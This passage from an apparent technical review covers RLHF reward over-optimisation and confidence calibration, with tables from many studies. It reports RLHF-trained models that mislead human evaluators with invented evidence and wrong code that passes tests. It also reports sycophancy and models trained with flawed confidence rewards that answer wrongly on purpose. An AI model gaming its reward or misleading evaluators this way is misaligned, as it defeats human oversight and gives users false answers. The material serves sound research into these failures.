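| Passage, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passage, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

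Actual correctness barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance, even though the people whose judgments trained that reward model had worked without a time limit. After RLHF, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

One caveat to the programming result is that it didn't involve a reward model. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, to imitate evaluators who mostly wrote a few easy tests. When they trained on true correctness as a control, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The study doesn't show how the result would change with evaluators who had more time, or with today's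 much stronger models.

### Remedies

**Early stopping.** The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that other settings might give a different result. The proxy's score doesn't show when the peak has passed, so developers need an independent check of quality. As a rough guide, Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the KL limit by about 2.3 nats.

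**Fresh comparisons.** Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's replies and retrain the reward model, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls effective but expensive and slow. If *a* and *b* stayed constant, Gao and colleagues' formula would give a peak four times as high after four rounds as after one. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds with small models and a gold reward model, and the gains were much smaller than that. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the improvement shrank after the third. Keeping all the old comparisons worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice, because policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

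**Ensembles.** A random error in one reward model is less likely to appear in several. If three models give a strange reply scores of 5, 4 and −3, the average is 2, but a cautious developer can use the minimum, −3. Wolf and colleagues note that plain averaging had brought only limited improvements in earlier work, and consider ensembles more promising when combined with such caution. They combined reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, taking the minimum score, or averaging their weights to make a single model. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with all three methods. An ensemble also doesn't help when the labellers were wrong, because all its models learn the same mistake.

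**Constrained optimisation.** A constraint can target a known mistake. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of replies that endorse a false belief, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would hold agreement at 20%. They prove that this meets the constraint with the smallest possible change to the trained policy, measured by KL divergence. The method requires a way to recognise false beliefs and replies that agree with them. If supervised fine-tuning has already made a model sycophantic, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest, keeping sycophancy at that level won't fix the problem.

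Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic just by adding a request for truthful replies to the conversation it scored. They also compared Claude 2's reward model with a perfect one that always preferred truthful replies, using each to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies picked by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the perfect one. Presumably, some sycophantic picks remained because, for some misconceptions, none of the 4,096 replies corrected the user.

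## What preference training does to calibration

A mistaken reward model can make a policy's answers worse, but preference training can distort the policy's probabilities even when the reward model is right and the answers are improving.

### Calibration before preference training

Pre-training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose one token follows a passage 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. The average penalty is 0.61 if the model gives them 70% and 30%, 0.69 if it gives them 50% each, and 0.76 if it gives them 90% and 10%. The true split gives the lowest average penalty, so the penalty is a proper scoring rule, and a model that minimises it on enough text will have calibrated token probabilities.

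The same incentive applies when the next token answers a question. A model that can rule out two of four options but can't choose between the others does best by giving each of those 50%. These probabilities are predictions about text, so if most web pages repeat a misconception, the model should give it a high probability even though it is false. Overfitting can also spoil calibration. Guo and colleagues' overconfident image classifiers were trained to minimise the same kind of loss, but on the same images many times, while a language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times.

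Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, checked this on Anthropic's pre-trained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on several benchmarks, including MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) and even TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

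The question format mattered a great deal. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Kadavath and colleagues also didn't expect calibrated probabilities when a model answers without seeing the options, because it then splits its probability among phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

### How the reward sharpens probabilities

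Suppose a pre-trained model gives one answer with probability 70% and another with probability 30%, and these probabilities match how often each answer is correct on questions like this. The reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the first answer's odds by exp(1/0.5), or 7.4, so they rise from 2.3 to 17.2. The trained model gives the first answer with probability 94.5%, but that answer is still correct only 70% of the time.

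Rewarding the first answer is reasonable because it is more likely to be correct. A reply sampled from the original model is correct 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and one from the trained model is correct 68% of the time. Training therefore gives users better answers, but it makes the model's probabilities less reliable.

A well-calibrated reward model doesn't prevent this. If the labellers are exactly as unsure as the model, 70% of them will choose the first answer, and the reward model will learn a score gap of 0.85. With β at 0.5, training still raises the probability of the first answer from 70% to 93%, because the same evidence in effect enters the objective twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward.

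### Temperature scaling

The usual correction after training is temperature scaling, which divides the log-probabilities of the possible answers by a number T and converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. Values of T above 1 pull the probabilities closer together without changing the order of the answers. At T = 2.5, for instance, the 94.5% above becomes 76%. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

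In a brief side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues examined a policy trained with Bai and colleagues' RLHF method. Its raw probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

Whether one temperature is enough depends on how the rewards vary between questions. The table compares two cases, both with β = 0.5. In one, the better answer always scores 1 point more. In the other, the score gap equals the original model's log-odds, as it would if labellers shared the model's uncertainty.

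| Correct probability | Fixed gap, after training | Fixed gap, rescaled with T = 3.36 | Matching gap, after training | Matching gap, rescaled with T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 70% | 93% | 70% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 78% | 99.9% | 90% |

With a matching gap, training multiplies every log-odds by three, and a single temperature reverses it exactly. With a fixed gap, the temperature that corrects the middle row leaves the top row too confident and the bottom row not confident enough. If the reward favours the less likely answer by 1 point, training would cut the better answer from 70% to 24%, and temperature scaling can't restore the order. A single temperature worked in Kadavath and colleagues' test, which suggests that their policy's distortion was closer to the matching case.

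### Before-and-after measurements

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the model's confidence in each lettered option against its accuracy on part of MMLU. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained one was significantly less calibrated on the same questions. The model's ability to answer stayed about the same, with the two versions averaging 73.7% and 74.0% on multiple-choice exam questions. But post-training included steps besides preference training, and OpenAI gave almost no details of them, so the plot can't show how much of the change came from RLHF.

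*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports a newer result of the same kind. On MMLU, the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated, while several post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. The effect therefore isn't unique to GPT-4, but Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and is small by current standards.

The evidence for the largest recent systems is only indirect, partly because their developers seldom release the pre-trained versions needed for comparison. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, estimated confidence from how consistently a model gave the same answer to a repeated question. Over ten datasets, GPT-5 had an average accuracy of 69% and a Brier score of 0.19, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 78% and 0.15. Using each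 model's average accuracy as its confidence on every question would give Brier scores of about 0.21 and 0.17, so the consistency of their answers added little information about which ones were right. This fits with sharpening but doesn't establish it, because other stages of training could have had the same effect. For example, RLVR that rewards only correctness also encourages confident guessing.

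The effect probably persists in current models, then, though nobody outside the developers can say how large it is.

### Asking the model for a number

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities at all, but a user can ask any of them how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared such verbalised confidence with sampling, in which they asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. In one version the model gave a single guess with a probability. In another it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the likeliest. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent for three of the five models:

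| Model | Questions | Sampling | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 7.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 21.9 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 44.5 | 35.0 | 19.8 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 7.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ | 21.6 | 26.5 | 15.1 |
| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 43.2 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | TriviaQA | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
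| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | SciQ | 26.6 | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | TruthfulQA | 40.5 | 38.6 | 23.1 |

Stated probabilities usually had lower error than token probabilities, and considering several answers first often helped a lot, as it does with people. Reasoning step by step before stating a probability did not help. Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter Llama less well calibrated. After preference training, a model therefore seems to retain some information about its uncertainty that it can write down, even when its token probabilities no longer reflect it.

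The advantage of stated probabilities over sampling is smaller in Brier score than in ECE. After temperature scaling, sampling had the better Brier score on trivia for both GPT-4 (0.077, against 0.084 for a single stated guess) and Llama 2 (0.156 against 0.186). On TruthfulQA, stated probabilities were clearly better for GPT-4 (0.227 against 0.362), but their ECE before scaling was still poor, at 35%.

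### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Sharpening changes the probabilities of answers, and it can happen without a preference for any particular tone. Separately, if the reward model scores confident wording higher, training can raise the confidence that the model states.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this using reply pairs from RewardBench. They made two copies of each reply, then added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one and the same line with a low number to the other. They chose the high numbers at random from 7 to 10 and the low ones from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the reply was the good or the bad one of its pair. When the good reply carried a low number and the bad reply a high one, the models scored the bad reply above the good one much more often than they did without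 the confidence lines.

Preference-trained models also stated higher confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, two supervised models gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores, while their preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top. One of these versions was trained with PPO and the other with direct preference optimisation.

For Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence in nine of twelve comparisons with the supervised model, although Leng and colleagues describe the overall effect as a degradation. Higher accuracy explains much of the drop in ECE. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 44% to 26%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level it used, its average stated confidence rose only from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

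A better test of the mechanism is what happened when the PPO prompts themselves asked for confidence scores, so that the ordinary reward model could act on them directly. These are the ECE figures for Llama3-8B in percent, when it answered without reasoning first:

| Questions | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
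| SciQ | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Adding the prompts made calibration worse on every test shown, which is fairly good evidence that the policy acquires the reward model's bias toward high numbers. The last two columns show results for methods that correct this bias.

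The reward models' preference for stated confidence doesn't show that labellers dislike doubt, because preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores. The models must have extrapolated from something else, perhaps from assertive phrasing in the replies that labellers chose. The evidence about people is thin and mixed. Bai and colleagues' reward model sometimes scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest "I don't know", but InstructGPT's labellers seem to have rewarded too much hedging. Researchers could settle the question by showing people identical answers with high and low stated confidence, as Leng and colleagues did with reward models.

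The remedy depends on the cause of the bias. If it comes from the reward model's extrapolation, more varied training data should reduce it. If labellers mark down answers that express doubt, a more accurate reward model won't help, and developers would need to give labellers different instructions or use a different reward. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also favour guessing over admitting doubt, even when no human judges the answers.

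Not all overconfidence comes from preference training. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which pre-trained models were also overconfident.

### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues' first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each preference pair becomes four replies, because the good and the bad reply each appear with a high and a low confidence score. The additional training minimises

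loss = −log σ(r(good, high) − r(good, low)) − log σ(r(bad, low) − r(bad, high))

so the reward model learns to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The labels come from the existing comparisons, and nobody has to check whether any answer is correct.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. The program removes the confidence line, scores the bare reply and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

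reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. A reply that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A reply that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

Both repairs reduced ECE, as the table shows, and scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. A version for direct preference optimisation also reduced the error. But stated confidence didn't become a much better guide to which answers were right. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one (counting ties as half) was 58% after ordinary PPO, 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C. ECE fell mostly because the models stated lower confidence for right and wrong answers alike.

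PPO-C also doesn't reward honest probabilities. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the policy does best by stating 100% for a reply whose expected score is above the running average and 0% for any other. The score still reflects a reward model's approval, so a false reply that scores well would get a higher reward if the policy stated it with certainty.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

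Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which Liu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research introduced, uses the model's judgment of its own performance to re-rank its replies. They call it preference optimisation, but the rewards come from computed scores instead of human comparisons. The method builds on GRPO and works as follows:

1. The model writes several replies to a question and attaches a confidence score to every sentence.
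2. The program estimates the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence from its consistency with other sampled answers. A sentence counts as faithful if the stated score is close to that estimate.
3. The model predicts what share of its scores are faithful. The program computes Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².
4. For replies with above-average faithfulness, the program multiplies that part of the advantage by 1 + Z. It leaves the other replies unchanged.

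If 80% of a reply's scores are faithful and the model predicts 80%, Z is 1 and the faithfulness advantage doubles. If the model predicts 20%, Z is 0.64 and the advantage grows by 64%. The total also includes separate rewards for correct answers, for calibration against correctness and for the right format.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

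| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

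RLMF clearly improved faithfulness, but its Brier score was worse for Llama and better for Qwen than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. The comparison also leaves some doubt about the mechanism, because part of the gain may come from the multiplier. It is always between 1 and 2, so it gives faithful replies more weight even when the self-assessment is poor.

A second stage uses another language model to turn the scores into phrases such as "probably". Human raters greatly preferred this wording to that of an earlier method, which repeated the same hedges. Since both methods produce hedged answers, this comparison doesn't show whether people prefer them to confident ones.

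Faithfulness is also a different target from calibration. A model that repeats the same misconception in every sample is faithful if it reports near certainty. In the sharpening example, a faithful report from the trained model would be 94.5%, although the answer is right only 70% of the time. RLMF's separate calibration reward discourages this overconfidence, but the part of the reward that the self-assessment amplifies does not.

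### Training or rescaling

Temperature scaling takes much less work than any of these methods, so it is the natural baseline. It also works on stated probabilities. In Tian and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 on SciQ, it cut the ECE for single stated guesses from 23.4% to 8.4%. A developer who needs probabilities for a narrow, stable task and has a few hundred questions with known answers should probably try it first.

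Rescaling is less reliable when the questions vary. On TruthfulQA, it reduced GPT-4's error for sampled answers only from 44.5% to 33.4%. It also leaves the chatbot's reply unchanged, so readers still see the same confident sentences, whereas Leng and colleagues' methods and RLMF change what the model writes. If a model states 95% confidence for every answer, rescaling can only change every 95% to another figure, such as 70%, which still doesn't show which answers are wrong.

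## Rewards that make honest probabilities the best answer

Temperature scaling and the repairs by Leng and colleagues both work around a reward that doesn't measure probability. A more direct approach is to check whether each answer is right and score the model's stated confidence against the result. This requires questions with checkable answers, so the method builds on RLVR rather than human comparisons.

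### What a correctness reward leaves out

As the treaty-year example showed, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for any other response encourages guessing and does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, as GRPO trained it on mathematics with this kind of reward. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so right and wrong answers ended up with nearly the same confidence.

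Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied decisions among fixed options. They defined confidence as the probability of the single token that names the chosen option. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples from each of two tasks, which were answering common-sense questions and flagging unsafe prompts. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to name the option immediately, while GRPO let them reason first and rewarded only the right choice. The table gives accuracy and then expected calibration error (ECE), both in percent, for the largest model:

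| Test | Original | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5, 16.8 | 81.3, 6.0 | 83.8, 14.8 | 82.4, 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 91.6, 7.2 | 91.8, 4.3 | 94.4, 4.9 | 95.6, 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8, 17.3 | 88.1, 3.9 | 88.8, 10.7 | 88.5, 7.1 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 83.6, 15.5 | 86.8, 6.8 | 86.2, 13.5 | 88.7, 6.4 |

After GRPO, the ECE is always within 1.5 points of the error rate, as it would be for a model that is almost certain of everything. GRPO lowered the ECE mainly by making the model's answers more accurate. The original model was just as overconfident, so RLVR neither caused nor removed the overconfidence in this experiment.

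Two further tests suggest why. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the original models, and in at least 94% of them the chosen option had a probability above 0.99. GRPO reinforces answers that the model already produces, and these models produced hardly any doubtful ones. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that favoured a different option, the model switched to that option at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The last token seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability carries little information about whether the reasoning is sound.

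Their correction removes the decision token from the GRPO update and trains it with a separate loss. This loss pushes the chosen option's probability towards 1 if the answer was right, and pushes all the options towards equal probability if it was wrong. ECE fell in all twelve combinations of model and test, and accuracy stayed within about three points of ordinary GRPO.

Even with this correction, the training target isn't an honest probability. With two options and an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A perfectly trained model would give that answer a probability of 80% instead of 60%.

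### Proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability *q* equals the true probability *p*. The rule is strictly proper if every other value of *q* gives a higher expected penalty.

For the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

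The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper. In the treaty example, where *p* is 0.6, the squared term adds 0.16 if the model states 1, which raises its average loss from 0.24 to 0.40.

Some sensible-looking penalties don't make the honest probability the best answer. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome, and the true probability were 0.6. The average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1, so the model would learn to round every confidence to 0 or 1.

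The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log *q* for a right answer and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The slope of the expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the minimum is again at *q* = *p*. The logarithmic score penalizes very confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer stated at 99% gets a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score, and a wrong answer stated at 100% gets an infinite penalty.

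Both proofs assume the answer is fixed, but a language model also chooses its answer. Under a reward based only on the Brier score, a best guess with a 60% chance of being right, honestly stated at 60%, receives an expected penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% receives no penalty.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by combining the two rewards. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

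reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is the chance of being right minus the expected Brier penalty:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*, the true probability that the answer is correct. That reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct. If it states those probabilities as its confidence, the expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. Giving the first answer with a confidence of 1 has an expected reward of 0.20, and giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0.

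Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks this. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.27 the expected reward is about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. Even an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.07 on average. The model would therefore do best to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 0.65.

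The log score penalizes a right answer too heavily when the model thought it unlikely. Damani and colleagues proved that, at every stated probability q, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for correctness. For the Brier score, the excess is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. For the log score, it is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0. Any bounded proper score works if the correctness reward is large enough.

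Damani and colleagues started with the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The model reasoned, gave an answer, wrote an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

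The next table shows results from the HotpotQA run. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
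| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy to within a point and almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, RLCR roughly halved the calibration error the model had before training, while RLVR increased it. The results were similar in the mathematics run, where RLCR got 72.7% of problems right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, and RLVR got 72.9% right with an ECE of 0.26.

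Most of this gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis, which RLVR models normally don't produce. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to RLVR's 92.

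When a model answered the same question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. But on unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 1, which can't be right when only one answer is correct.

### Rewarding Doubt

The log score is still safe to use if the model has no control over the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes confidence as a bet. A higher stated confidence *q* brings a higher reward if the answer is right and a larger penalty if it is wrong. The reward is log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, with *q* kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that no penalty is infinite.

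During training, the model first answers the question. With that answer fixed, it then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and PPO rewards only that number. A deliberately wrong answer could earn a good reward here too, but training never reinforces the choice of answer.

The main experiment trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on trivia questions from TriviaQA:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
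|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated confidence | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 | 52.6% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

PPO-M and PPO-C, Leng and colleagues' corrections for preference training, hardly helped on this test. They rely on a reward model's scores, whereas Rewarding Doubt checks whether the answers are correct. The probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had a slightly lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt. But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it doesn't change what the model writes.

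The same group applied the reward to medical diagnosis. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used hospital records of 2,400 patients, each with one of four abdominal diseases such as appendicitis. One agent names the most likely disease and its confidence. A second agent reads both and either orders another test or makes the diagnosis. The agents share one language model, which is trained alternately to name the right disease, state honest confidence and choose tests economically. For the confidence stage, the researchers kept the log reward but replaced PPO with GRPO.

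Training reduced the first agent's ECE from 0.069 to 0.037 and raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 81.9%. The whole system averaged 81% accuracy across the four diseases, with tests costing about $1,300 per patient. An untrained system that also ordered its own tests averaged 75% at about $1,480. These results don't show that calibrated confidence improved the decisions, because no experiment removed only the confidence training. The records contain only the tests that doctors had actually ordered, so the system could learn to skip some of them but not to try a new approach.

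### A test for confidence rewards

In their comparison of reward functions, Tan and colleagues worked out when a reward of this kind encourages deliberate mistakes. They write f(q) for the reward when an answer stated with confidence q is right, and g(q) for the reward when it is wrong. If the rewards make honesty the best policy, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p) on average, and the slope of this quantity with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). A more likely answer therefore earns at least as much as a less likely one, as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Since *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls, this condition holds at every confidence level if it holds at zero.

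RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when stated with 0% confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty makes the reward fail, because a right answer stated with 0% confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one earns 0. With the doubled penalty, an answer that has probability p of being right, and is honestly stated with that confidence, earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half.

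Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) with several rewards to test whether models exploit these weaknesses in practice. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns come from a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
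| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 31.7 |

When trained with the Brier score alone or the log score alone, the model stopped giving right answers. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the number of right answers on HotpotQA by about 15% for easy questions and by more than half for hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no damage on BigMath, so testing a reward on one dataset can miss a flaw that ruins training on another. A log score with a much smaller weight, about 0.19, passes the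 test for all confidences above 0.5%, and it didn't reduce accuracy.

Rewards that pass the test can still push a model's errors in different directions. The Brier score penalizes overstating and understating confidence equally. The hybrid in the last row gives a reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Stating the true chance still maximizes the expected reward, but when that chance is 0.6, stating 0.8 lowers the expected reward by about 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by only 0.038. A model that never learns its chances exactly would therefore do better to err on the low side. In most of the experiments, rewards with this bias produced less overconfident models than rewards with the opposite bias.

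The choice could be useful where overconfidence is especially harmful, but the hybrid's accuracy on DeepMath fell far below that of the other rewards that pass the test. The hybrid's incentives don't explain this drop, so a reward can apparently pass the test and still train poorly.

### Several answers with probabilities

A model trained with RLCR gives one answer and one probability. But a doctor whose patient has a fever and a cough may want several plausible diagnoses, such as tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis, with a probability for each. Asking a model trained on single answers repeatedly is not much help, because it tends to give the same answer each time.

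Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write *K* different answers in a single response, each with its own confidence. The reward is

(number of right answers) − (average of the K Brier penalties)

They used K = 3 on three datasets. In DDXPlus, the task is to name the diseases that fit a patient's symptoms, and several can be correct. Each HotpotQA question has one right answer, but some of the paragraphs needed to find it are missing. MBPP contains short programming tasks, each with many possible solutions. For comparison, the researchers sampled three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

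| Dataset and training | Right answers per set | Tokens | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, single answers | 0.65 | 1,378 | 55% | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus, sets of three | 0.77 | 510 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, single answers | 0.22 | 1,782 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, sets of three | 0.27 | 622 | 19% | 0.31 |
| MBPP, single answers | 0.89 | 518 | 27% | 0.53 |
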